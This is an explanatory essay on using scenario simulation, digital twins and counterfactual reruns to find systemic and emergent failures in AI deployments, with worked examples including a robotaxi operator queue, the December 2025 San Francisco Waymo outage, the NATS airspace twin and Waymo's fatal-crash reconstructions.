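# Scenario-based simulation for finding systemic and emergent risks in AI deployment

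## Component failures, systemic failures and emergent failures

Scenario-based simulation is a way to find out what may go wrong when an organisation deploys an AI system. The organisation builds a model of the setting (a city's streets, a customer-service desk, a market), places the AI system or a stand-in for it inside, and runs it through far more situations than anyone could stage in reality. The system may be a single chat assistant, a fleet of driverless cars, or a group of agents, which are AI systems that plan, act through tools and observe the results in a loop. Simulation can test one part at a time, but it is harder to use it to find failures that no test of a single part would reveal.

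A scenario is a specified starting situation and series of outside events in which someone runs a system and observes it. An example is "Power fails across a third of the city on a Saturday afternoon, with 800 robotaxis on the road." A simulation run is one execution of a scenario in a model of the world, with one random draw for each thing left to chance, such as which car is at which junction and how long each human helper takes to answer. One scenario can therefore produce thousands of runs with different outcomes.

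A component failure occurs when one part, such as a car or a model, does not do what its specification requires. A systemic failure is a failure of the whole arrangement of systems, people and shared resources, and it can occur while each part works as specified. An emergent failure arises from interaction over time, and examining the parts one by one does not reveal it. An unintended consequence is an effect of deploying a system that its deployer neither intended nor foresaw, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

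These categories overlap, and they do not rank failures by size. A fire in one electrical substation can cut power to a third of a city, so a component failure can have a systemic result. Two robotaxis that meet in a narrow alley, each programmed to give way, may both wait until a human intervenes. That failure is emergent because each car would behave sensibly alone, but its effects are local. Two language-model agents that keep answering each other's messages are a similar case.

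Unintended consequences can occur in any of these categories. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. CNN found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but create new problems, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A month later, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) described how holiday gridlock held Waymo cars in place until their batteries ran flat, and the dead cars then blocked traffic for hours. This case is hard to classify because batteries normally run down after long idling, so an empty one is not clearly a component failure.

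### The same average and a different risk

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the number of agents failing at once follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The count nearly always falls between 4 and 16, and the chance of 30 or more simultaneous failures is below one in a million, so the company can plan for these failures with a few spare staff.

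Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents run on one shared model that fails in 1 percent of conditions, and that they all face the same condition at the same time, such as a change in the format of a database they all query. All the agents then fail in 1 condition out of 100, and none fail in the rest. The average number of failures is still 10, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 99. The probability that all 1,000 fail together rises from 10 to the power of minus 2,000 under independence to 1 in 100. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

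Real fleets lie between the extremes. For N agents that each fail with probability p, where the failures of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number failing is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.01, which a tester comparing two agents would hardly notice, more than triples the standard deviation, from 3.1 to 10.4. Because ρ is multiplied by N − 1, a slight dependence between agents matters more as a company deploys more copies.

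The agents in this example never exchange messages, so their joint failure is systemic but not emergent. A supplier who promised 99 percent reliability has kept that promise whether the fleet's agents are independent or identical. Testing a single agent cannot distinguish the two fleets, because a single agent fails 1 percent of the time in each. The tester has to put many agents in the same condition at once and count the failures.

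### A queue for fifty operators

Components begin to interact when they compete for the same resource. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 robotaxis share 50 remote operators. Occasionally a car's software requires a human's confirmation, and the car stands still until an operator answers. Each answer takes an operator one minute, so together they can give 50 answers a minute.

On an ordinary day, each of the city's 1,000 cars sends a request after every 50 minutes of driving. That makes about 20 requests a minute, so fewer than half of the operators are busy and about 20 cars are standing at any moment. Then something changes in the streets, and each car sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 200 requests a minute, four times the 50 that the operators can answer. But each car stops until its request has been dealt with.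 At 50 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 20 minutes, so it drives for 5 minutes and spends 15 waiting in the queue or being served. At any moment, about 750 cars are standing in the road, and the 250 still driving send 50 requests a minute, which matches what the operators can handle.

| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Cars driving | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
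| 50 minutes | about 20 | 980 | 20 |
| 19 minutes | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 250 | 750 |

The table shows a threshold at one request per 19 minutes of driving, though random bunching of requests, which the table leaves out, would start some queueing a little earlier. Until requests become more frequent than that, the fleet looks healthy and the operators only look busier. Beyond that point, every further request leaves more cars standing. The change is also quick. If requests arrive at random, half the fleet is standing less than six minutes after the rate jumps. To prevent this by hiring, the company would need about 167 operators instead of 50.

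Each car follows its rule and each operator answers in a minute. The failure is systemic and emergent, and a test of one car with one operator would never show it.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Something close to the invented case happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation of the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, cut power to nearly a third of the city, traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in lanes and junctions. According to Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they could also ask a remote human for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests that led to a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation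 rule out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting it to its current scale.

The most detailed evidence on how much the queue contributed to the trouble is what Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in January. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for the first hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to climb well above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo said cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer only "in a subset of cases". It suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM.

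The same filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines such events. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that not all the stops were at dark signals and that some came from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour. After a hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet had only 829 cars. The figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. On average, each car had about two such stops in eleven hours. Each car in the invented fleet stops every twenty minutes, so the real event was far milder across the whole period, though it may have been much worse for an hour or so around 6 PM. Nobody outside the company and its regulator can check, because Waymo has not published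 how long the stops lasted or how many of them the queue caused.

According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city logged 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFCTA reported that at the March hearing Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge of confirmation requests, so the overload had also slowed the channel the city could have used to report it. Yet most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended rides. Cars still crossing junctions on their way to depots could explain this, but the timing also fits ordinary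 gridlock. SFMTA conceded that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the stoppage to the loss of the 5G network, which cut the cars off from their base. A bystander could not tell a disconnected car from one in a queue, but extra operators would help only the car in the queue. Waymo did not mention a lost network in its answer to the regulator's question about causes, though it told the hearing that its system had been overwhelmed. A fair reading is that the queue was real and that Waymo named it as a contributor, but the queue's share of the stoppage is unknown.

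Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, compared with one for every 20 at the invented desk. This ratio cannot show how close the company runs to the threshold without the normal rate of requests and the time per answer. The repairs are more informative, because they show that the company chose, in the table's terms, to lengthen the interval between requests. Since December, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer such requests. Two days after the outage, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no apparent software failure in the cars but an "operational management failure".

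### Why simulate at all

The hypothetical queue can be analyzed with a few lines of arithmetic. If that were true of every systemic failure, nobody would need a simulator. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives the best argument that some systemic failures can't be analyzed this way.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system S made of small parts, whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule D, the "microdynamic". A large-scale property P of S is weakly emergent if one can derive it from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly, feeding in the external conditions, and checking whether P appears. The external conditions are the starting state, any outside inputs and, where D involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. These are nearly the same as the inputs to a simulation run, which are a scenario and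 one draw of everything random.

Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows, leaves debris and sends smaller patterns moving across the grid. Bedau's answer to whether it would grow for ever was that, as far as anyone knows, one can only let it run and watch. It settles down after 1,103 steps, but understanding every cell perfectly would not help anyone predict that. If a fleet or a market of AI systems behaves like this, inspecting the parts more carefully will not reveal how the whole behaves. Someone has to run either the real system or a model of it, and a model can fail without stranding anyone.

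Critics have objected that the definition describes only the limits of what people can work out, not anything in the world itself. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a philosophical paper that tries to repair the idea, attributes that objection to Wilson (2013) among others. Bedau had already responded to it in 1997, arguing that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation does not come from human limitations. The dispute matters less to engineers than to metaphysicians, because anyone who cannot derive the outcome has to simulate it, whatever the reason. If the critics are right, though, the need may be temporary, because someone may find a shortcut.

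It helps to look for a shortcut before simulating. Bedau granted that derivation by simulation can obscure a simpler large-scale explanation, as it would for the robotaxi desk. A detailed simulation of 1,000 cars would show about 750 of them standing, but it would hide the single division that explains why in a log of every junction. Because that division gives the number of standing cars without a simulation, the number is not weakly emergent by Bedau's strict definition, though it is an emergent failure in the looser sense engineers use.

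The positions of the cars are harder to calculate. A commentary published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that images from the December outage showed some robotaxis blocking others. To clear the street, operators may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent. The outcome depends on the street layout, the order in which remote staff answer the cars, and the human drivers caught between them, so a simple formula can't predict it.

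### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties that together make a system prone to accidents. A system is complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another with little slack, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, and no design can rule this out. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the character of the system, and he noted that safety devices can add to the complexity that causes them.

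The San Francisco case fits rather well. The confirmation rule was a safety measure, but it coupled each car to remote staff and gave it no fallback while it waited for an answer. Traffic lights without power, a rush of requests, a jammed hotline and congested streets were each manageable, but together they held up an ambulance. A looser design, in which a car pulls over if it gets no answer within a minute or so, would have interrupted this chain of events at one point, at least where there was room at the kerb.

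The main objection to Perrow's theory comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers are as complex and tightly coupled as anything on Perrow's list, yet they have avoided the catastrophes his theory would predict. Perrow's defenders can reply that "sooner or later" sets no deadline, but that makes the theory hard to refute. Complexity and tight coupling probably raise the risk, and organisations differ a good deal in how they manage it. The theory gives a strong reason to simulate whole systems, but it also implies that no list of scenarios can cover every possible combination of failures.

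### Scenarios on paper and scenarios in a simulator

Much of what is called scenario analysis involves no simulator. One example is *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), published in December 2025 by the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. It aims to identify risks that come from AI systems acting on one another. It defines a risk as systemic if the event would significantly impair a socio-technical system or a large part of it, or could seriously damage social values, assets or goods. This definition is based on how much harm results, whereas the definition of systemic failure given earlier is based on what fails. A slow loss of trust across a society would therefore count as systemic here, even without a breakdown on any particular day.

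They describe a setting in detail, draw the agents and the information flows between them in their own graphical notation, and reason from published research about which patterns could form. They do this for two settings. The first is a hierarchical smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents trade and manage power. The patterns they describe there are herding among trading agents that makes prices volatile, tacit collusion in the energy market, chaotic price movements when different kinds of agents trade, and forms of communication that the agents develop among themselves. The second setting is social welfare, where they describe implicit social scoring, a rating of people that emerges from the interaction of AI agents.

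A study on paper takes little effort and can cover matters that nobody knows how to program, such as a shift in social norms, but it can't be used to estimate how often a pattern would occur or how strong it would be. To simulate herding in the grid, someone would have to decide how many agents trade, what each of them observes and how fast prices respond, and the resulting estimate would depend on those decisions. Analysis on paper should therefore come first, to identify the interactions worth modelling, followed by simulation to test whether they do any damage at realistic sizes and speeds.

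The numbers are needed because a system can reach an equilibrium and still fail. Darius and colleagues use an existing classification to sort emergent behaviour by its feedback. When the whole system sends its parts a mixture of reinforcing and inhibiting signals, it usually settles into an equilibrium. When the signals are all of one kind, it tends to become unstable, and they regard this unstable kind as the likely source of systemic risk. One of their examples is AI models that supply training data to each other and deteriorate together. The classification is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but the desk with fifty operators also settles into an equilibrium, because stationary cars send no new requests, and three quarters of the fleet are then blocking the road.

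## What a digital twin is and what organisations build under that name

The desk with fifty operators took only a few numbers to describe because it didn't have to match a real company. An organisation that wants to know how its own fleet, call centre or network will behave with an AI system in it needs a model of that particular arrangement. The fashionable name for such a model is a digital twin. The name implies that the model matches one real system and keeps matching it as it changes, but much of what companies and researchers publish under the name does neither.

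The most careful definition of a digital twin comes from the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), written by an expert committee. A twin must imitate the make-up, surroundings and behaviour of a real system, such as a machine, an organism or a city. It must also take in data from that system as it changes, make predictions, and inform decisions. The committee adapted a 2020 aerospace definition, adding that a twin must predict beyond the data already in hand and that information must flow both ways, so that measurements update the model and the model's output changes something in the real system. The return flow can be automatic, as when software steers a wind farm, or it can pass through a person who reads the prediction and decides what to do.

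The idea came from manufacturing, where Grieves described an early version in 2005 in work on managing products over their whole life. The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from NASA's technology planning, for a highly realistic simulation that would mirror the life of one particular vehicle in flight.

### Twins, shadows, models and sandboxes

A common typology, which *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) credits to Kritzinger and colleagues, sorts digital copies by which data flows between the copy and the original are automatic. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a car. An engineer's computer drawing of the car is a digital model, because no data pass automatically between the two. A dashboard that displays speed and mileage is a digital shadow, because data flow automatically from the car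 to the display but not back. In a digital twin, data also flow back automatically, so a change in the copy changes the car.

People also confuse twins with generic simulators and test sandboxes. A generic simulator represents a kind of system, such as city driving, without copying a particular city. A sandbox is a closed environment where software uses stand-ins for its real tools, so that its mistakes cause no harm.

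| | Copies one particular system | Data from that system | Results go back to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic simulator | No | None | No |
| Test sandbox | Not necessarily | None, or a one-off sample | No |
| Digital model | Yes | Someone enters them by hand | No automatic route |
| Digital shadow | Yes | Automatic and continuing | No |
| Digital twin | Yes | Automatic and continuing | Yes, directly or through a person |

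The arithmetic for the robotaxi desk is a small generic simulator. If a real company entered its own numbers of cars and operators, it would have a digital model of its desk. If the company then connected that model to the live log of requests, the model would become a digital shadow. It would become a digital twin once a manager used its forecast of the evening's queue to call in more staff.

The definitions disagree about that last step. Under the strict typology, a copy whose results reach the real system only through a manager's judgement is still a shadow, whereas the National Academies count it as a twin. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the connection should be automatic but may deliver a recommendation instead of direct control. The National Academies' definition is more workable for AI deployment, because a person or a board normally makes those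 decisions.

Organisations that build a twin before a launch face a further difficulty. The arrangement they want to study, with the AI system in it, does not exist yet and so produces no data. Until launch, they can at most build a twin of the existing setting and add the AI system to it.

### Building one for an AI deployment

The best-documented example comes from air traffic control. NATS, the main provider of air traffic services in the UK, has worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on a digital copy of the UK en route airspace (where aircraft fly between airports) that the London Area Control Centre manages. The partners built it to train and test AI controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin works, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and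 colleagues, 2026) sets out what evidence would justify trusting it. The builders wrote both papers, but they openly acknowledge gaps, and the steps they describe also apply to a bank or a call centre.

Builders of a digital twin first decide what to include, which Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, call a difficult task. The London twin covers controlled airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. It simplifies the busy layer below, where aircraft climb out of and descend into London's airports, and includes military and police flights only where they affect civil ones. Builders tend not to simulate neighbouring sectors. Aircraft outside the sectors under test normally follow recorded tracks, so they do not react if an AI controller creates trouble for the sector next door. Builders can avoid this by simulating that sector too, or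 by seating a human controller there, but only if they anticipate the problem.

A digital twin also copies processes and tools. An AI controller in the London copy can give eleven kinds of instruction, including headings, climbs and changes of speed. It cannot use holding patterns or give conditional instructions, such as slowing down 12 miles before a given point. An instruction to fly faster than some speed becomes an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Controllers use holding patterns to delay aircraft that have nowhere to go, so this omission matters most when the system is under strain. A copy of an office usually lacks the work that people do without a written procedure. According to *Digital Twins Move from the Asset to the Enterprise*, an essay from the business-software company Salesforce, only 60 to 70 percent of healthcare billing enquiries follow documented procedures, so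 a copy made from the manuals would miss the rest.

The copy is then filled with data from logs. NATS has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather. These records contain mistakes. For example, the operational system sometimes logs "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early, so the team uses radar data to see how long the pilot actually waited. The team also prefers to exclude flights in an emergency because they fall outside the copy's stated scope, although these flights would be the most useful for studying rare failures. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, find that simulated data in general also often lacks the noise and rare events of real operations, and that adding artificial noise seldom makes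 up the difference.

Builders must also model everyone and everything the AI system deals with. The industry's standard aircraft model produces a single climb or descent for each type of aircraft. The London copy instead draws speed, thrust and drag from distributions fitted to past flights, so the same instruction leads to a slightly different path in every run. In a test on one week of traffic from 2019, the London copy's most likely paths had an average error in descent rate of 566 feet per minute for Boeing 737-800s, compared with 1,009 for the standard model.

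People are harder to model than aircraft. A simple program simulates the pilots, who respond after a realistic delay and can misunderstand an instruction if the builders include that error. The program reproduces only the human errors that someone anticipated. It doesn't simulate pilots losing patience, inventing a workaround or gradually coming to trust the AI controller too much.

The testers then put the AI system into this setting. It should have the same model version, instructions, permissions and view of the world as the system that will be deployed. In the London copy, the AI controller sees a wind forecast, while a "true" wind that it cannot see moves the aircraft. Testers often leave out the human supervisor. Human controllers can watch a London simulation, question the AI's plans and take over an aircraft, but only when it runs at a pace a person can follow. The copy can also run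 at up to 200 times real speed, which is too fast for anyone to step in. Most of the thousands of runs that make simulation attractive therefore have no supervision, even if the deployment will have it.

The copy then has to reproduce recorded traffic. The team took 31 exercises from NATS's training college, where trainee controllers had worked through each one 32 times, and fed the trainees' instructions into the copy. On average, the simulated aircraft stayed well within 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways of their original positions. Instructors thought mismatches below these limits would hardly matter. But the original positions came from the college's own simulator, so this test compared one simulation with another, and an average can hide a few large errors. Other tests used real flights, but those records only cover what human controllers have done. If an AI controller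 gives instructions no human would give, there are no records to check the copy against. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that their twin is fit for its intended use.

All of this needs repeating when the airspace, the staff or the AI model changes. The National Academies want validation to be continual, and found that the literature is mostly about creating twins, with little on maintaining them. A twin of an AI deployment needs updating as the setting drifts, and also if the supplier replaces the model. Keane and colleagues propose an alarm that would warn AI controllers whenever live traffic moves outside the range in which the twin's predictions can be trusted.

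The London copy did not quite meet the National Academies' standard for a digital twin in January 2026. Pepper and colleagues list a live data feed among its sources, but Keane and colleagues describe the ability to handle live data, in one direction only, as still in development. In trials in January and August 2025, qualified assessors graded AI controllers as they would grade trainees. One controller, which follows hand-written rules, went from "Unsatisfactory" on all four competencies to "Satisfactory" on three. The project's clearest published benefit comes from these trials, which used the copied training course and so took place in an artificial sector rather than a copy of real airspace.

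### What other projects call a twin

*RAI Digital Twin*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, offers a template for building such a copy around an AI system (RAI stands for responsible AI). Before launch, developers run the AI system in a simulation of its surroundings. During operation, the simulation takes in real-time data, assesses what the AI system is about to do, and alerts the system or its user before a harmful decision takes effect. This second use fully meets the definition. CSIRO's list of known uses is less convincing because it contains only two driving simulators and a drone simulator. Someone could build a twin with these tools, but none of them is a twin of an organisation that runs an AI system. CSIRO acknowledges that the simulation could not fully represent the real world and that it adds to running costs.

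*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) proposes a more complete mechanism for computer security. A company under attack would take snapshots of its affected machines and run them in isolation as a replica. The method first tries the attacker's likely techniques on the replica to estimate the probability that an intruder can move from each machine to the next. A fast, abstract simulation uses these probabilities to compare orders of repair. A language model then suggests repair commands for the first machine in the chosen order, and the replica actually runs them, which engineers call emulation. The planner rejects any command that fails there.

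In three attack scenarios the method restored the network in about 90 percent of runs, compared with less than 75 percent for leading general-purpose models and between 50 and 65 percent for an earlier method that did not check commands in a replica. The whole experiment took place inside the replica, a small network of software containers with five servers that did not copy any real network. Commands were checked and scored in the same replica, which amounts to testing with a perfect copy. A company's snapshot would be slightly out of date and incomplete, so some commands that worked in the copy would fail on the real machines. The reported recovery times also exclude the time spent planning and checking. The method is designed to use a twin of a particular system to inform decisions about that system, but the experiment tested it only in a sandbox.

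Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* rightly puts "Digital Twin" in quotation marks. Salesforce uses eVerse to train and test AI agents for customer service, generating telephone calls with background noise, bad lines, varied accents and people talking over each other. All the data are synthetic, and the company advertises that customers' own records stay untouched. This protects privacy, but it also means that no data from a customer's business keep the copy up to date, so eVerse as described is a sandbox rather than a digital twin.

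Salesforce reports that it put its voice agent, Agentforce Voice, through thousands of simulated calls before launch, and that the agent struggled with regional dialects, misinterpreted overlapping speakers and broke down when callers changed their tone mid-conversation. The company gives no rate for any of these failures, before or after the repairs. It claims that training in eVerse raised success on business tasks from 19 to 88 percent. Separately, it reports that agents in a billing pilot with the hospital group UCSF Health could handle up to 88 percent of cases in preliminary evaluations. These are the vendor's own figures, and independent tests of eVerse are hard to find. The three faults are also component failures, which can be found by testing one agent on one call. Salesforce describes no failure that arose because many agents shared a database or a pool of human staff.

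Salesforce's larger ambition is the "enterprise digital twin", a replica of a whole business on which executives could test a reorganisation or a price rise. The company calls the concept "still nascent" and describes its present examples as single workflows. Its most developed case is the restaurant chain Wendy's, whose model covers 3,500 trucks, 34 distribution centres and 6,450 restaurants. Salesforce writes that during a syrup shortage the model identified the problem and simulated solutions in five minutes, which would once have taken a dozen people a day. If that is accurate, the Wendy's model comes closer to the definition than eVerse does, because it represents one company's supply chain and informed a decision about it. However, it models trucks and stock, and a replica of office work would also have to capture why people decide as they do. Salesforce admits that the data are often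 incomplete or scattered.

The security company StrongDM uses the term even more loosely. Its *Digital Twin Universe* is a set of imitations of outside services, such as Slack and Google Docs, and the company says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. Willison, a software developer who saw a demonstration, was struck that the coding agents could not see the scenarios used to test their work. Hiding the scenarios is good testing practice, but StrongDM describes simulating only the tools, not an organisation that uses them.

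### A sandbox with a better name

These cases support the objection that most organisational twins are really sandboxes. No one seems to have counted them across organisations, but there is a count for medicine. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare* compared 149 studies of patients' digital twins, published between 2017 and 2024, with the National Academies' criteria. Only 18 (12 percent) met the criteria in full, and only two mentioned the combination of checks on code, realism and uncertainty that the National Academies consider essential. The problem is not new. *Digital Twin* (2019), a review of the wider field, had already compared the level of integration that publications claimed with the level they had achieved. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) acknowledges that it describes a shadow,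 because security concerns make it very unlikely that a twin could control the system, but still calls it a twin.

The label matters because buyers and regulators may infer from it that someone has checked the copy against the real system and keeps it current. The National Academies' committee repeatedly heard that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of success. A manager who believes that a sandbox with invented customers is a digital twin may accept forecasts it cannot support, such as "2 percent of refunds will go wrong."

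A partial copy can still expose failures. The National Academies themselves ask only for enough detail to suit the purpose, and accept simplified models where those are sufficient. A voice agent that cannot follow a dialect in a simulated call will probably not follow it in a real one, and engineers can confirm the fault with a few real recordings. They need to simulate little more than the relevant part of the setting to discover that a failure is possible. Estimating how often it will happen is much harder, because the simulated mix of situations must also match the real one. A test that finds no failures provides no evidence about anything outside the part that was simulated.

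Both sides have a point, but for finding systemic failures, what a model covers matters more than whether it is called a digital twin. A crude model of Waymo's whole fleet and its remote staff, with no streets in it, could have shown the San Francisco backlog, which would not have appeared in a perfect live twin of a single car.

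## Counterfactual simulation, or rerunning a case with one thing changed

Counterfactual simulation means rerunning a recorded or simulated case with one thing changed and the rest held fixed, to see what would have happened. A single simulated run can show that a fleet of cars got stuck, but not why. The cars may have stopped at dark junctions because of a confirmation rule, or the streets might have jammed even without it. To find out whether the rule mattered, someone has to rerun the same evening without it.

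The computer scientist Judea Pearl described how to compute such an answer in three steps, which he called abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, the analyst infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened. In action, the analyst changes one thing in the model, overriding whatever normally determines it. In prediction, the analyst recomputes the outcome from the changed model and the inferred circumstances.

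In an invented crash, a driver doing 15 m/s (about 34 mph) rounds a bend and sees a stalled lorry 30 metres ahead. The car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and hits the lorry at 7.5 m/s. Would it have stopped in time if it had been going 12 m/s?

The hidden circumstance is the driver's reaction time. Slowing from 15 to 7.5 metres per second takes (15² − 7.5²) / (2 × 7.5) = 11.25 metres, so the car covered the other 18.75 metres in the 1.25 seconds before the brakes came on. The analyst then changes the initial speed to 12 metres per second and keeps the reaction time the same. At that speed, the car would have travelled 15 metres while this driver reacted and 9.6 metres while braking, and would have stopped 5.4 metres short of the lorry.

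A forecast estimates something different, such as how many drivers will hit something on that bend next year. It concerns no particular driver, so there is no reaction time to infer. An ordinary what-if run is easier to confuse with a counterfactual because it also sets the speed to 12 metres per second, but it draws a new reaction time at random. If the draw is 2 seconds, the car needs 33.6 metres to stop and hits the lorry. That run is a fair sample of what happens at 12 metres per second, but it gives the wrong answer about this crash because its driver reacts more slowly than the real one did.

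Abduction takes no extra work when the original case was itself a simulation, but for a real crash someone has to reconstruct the circumstances. A simulator generates its chance events from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence of random draws, so reusing the seed reproduces the same circumstances.

### Two versions on the same 10,000 seeds

Suppose a company runs versions A and B of an AI system on the same 10,000 seeds to find out whether B is safer.

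| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| A succeeds | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Version A fails in 2 percent of runs and version B in 1.5 percent, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. If each version had run on a separate set of 10,000 seeds, the standard error of that difference would be √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 10,000], or about 0.19 points. The true difference could then plausibly lie between 0.14 and 0.86 points.

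With shared seeds, the uncertainty comes only from the 70 seeds where the two versions had different outcomes. The standard error falls to √[(0.007 − 0.005²) / 10,000], or about 0.08 points, and the plausible range narrows to between 0.34 and 0.66 points. Without pairing, the company would need about 49,000 runs of each version to get the same precision. Pairing helps because when one version fails on a seed, the other usually does too, and these shared failures cancel out.

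Pairing also exposes the 10 failures that B introduced. The totals show only that B failed 50 fewer times, so anywhere from none to all of its 150 failures could be new. An engineer can open the 10 runs and look at what B did differently. These new failures may matter more than the 60 that B repaired, for example if A answered late in those 60 runs and B deleted a customer's records in the 10.

The two versions of a simulation must use the same random draws for the same events. If one version makes an extra draw early in a run, every later draw shifts, and the two no longer go through the same events. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence of draws.

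Language models make the runs harder to align. Laudy (2026) points out in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* that separate calls to a language model produce independent draws unless someone links them. If the draws behind A and B were independent, the two would fail together on only about 3 runs in 10,000, and 147 of B's 150 failures would look new. Engineers can use the same seed across calls, but Laudy warns that this imposes a link between the two outcomes without showing that the link is realistic.

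### Waymo's reruns of fatal crashes

The best-known use of counterfactual simulation on real cases is a study by Waymo's own researchers, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). They started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city in Waymo's Phoenix service area. They obtained records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed. They then excluded roles the software could not take, such as motorcyclists and pedestrians, and roads it did not serve, including those with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes.

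An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, for some cars, onboard data recorders. Its engineers did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why. In each crash, the initiator was the road user who made the first unexpected move, and the responder was the one who had to react. These labels do not assign blame. Waymo's software then replaced one driver at a time, taking 52 initiator roles and 39 responder roles.

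If the original driver was 20 mph over the limit, software replacing that driver and obeying the limit would reach the junction later and might never meet the other car. The researchers therefore shifted the software's timing so that the two cars would still collide if neither reacted. They started the software far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other car, and let it drive normally. The other car followed its original course without braking or swerving, even if the real driver had braked or swerved.

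Strictly speaking, this changes more than one thing. A literal counterfactual would have kept the late arrival, and some crashes would have counted as avoided for that reason alone. The aligned version is a harder test and more useful for judging how the software handles a dangerous encounter.

| Role replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
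| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The initiator result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. The software avoided those crashes by following the rules and waiting for a safe gap, and it never had to brake or swerve hard.

The responder roles were a harder test for the car. It avoided all ten pedestrian crashes but only mitigated four others, all involving a vehicle turning left across its path. In the best of these four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph. In the worst, it fell from 43 to 35 mph, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48 to 37 percent. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light. The 82 percent is also imprecise because there were only 39 cases. If they were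 a random sample of such crashes, the true figure could lie between about 67 and 91 percent.

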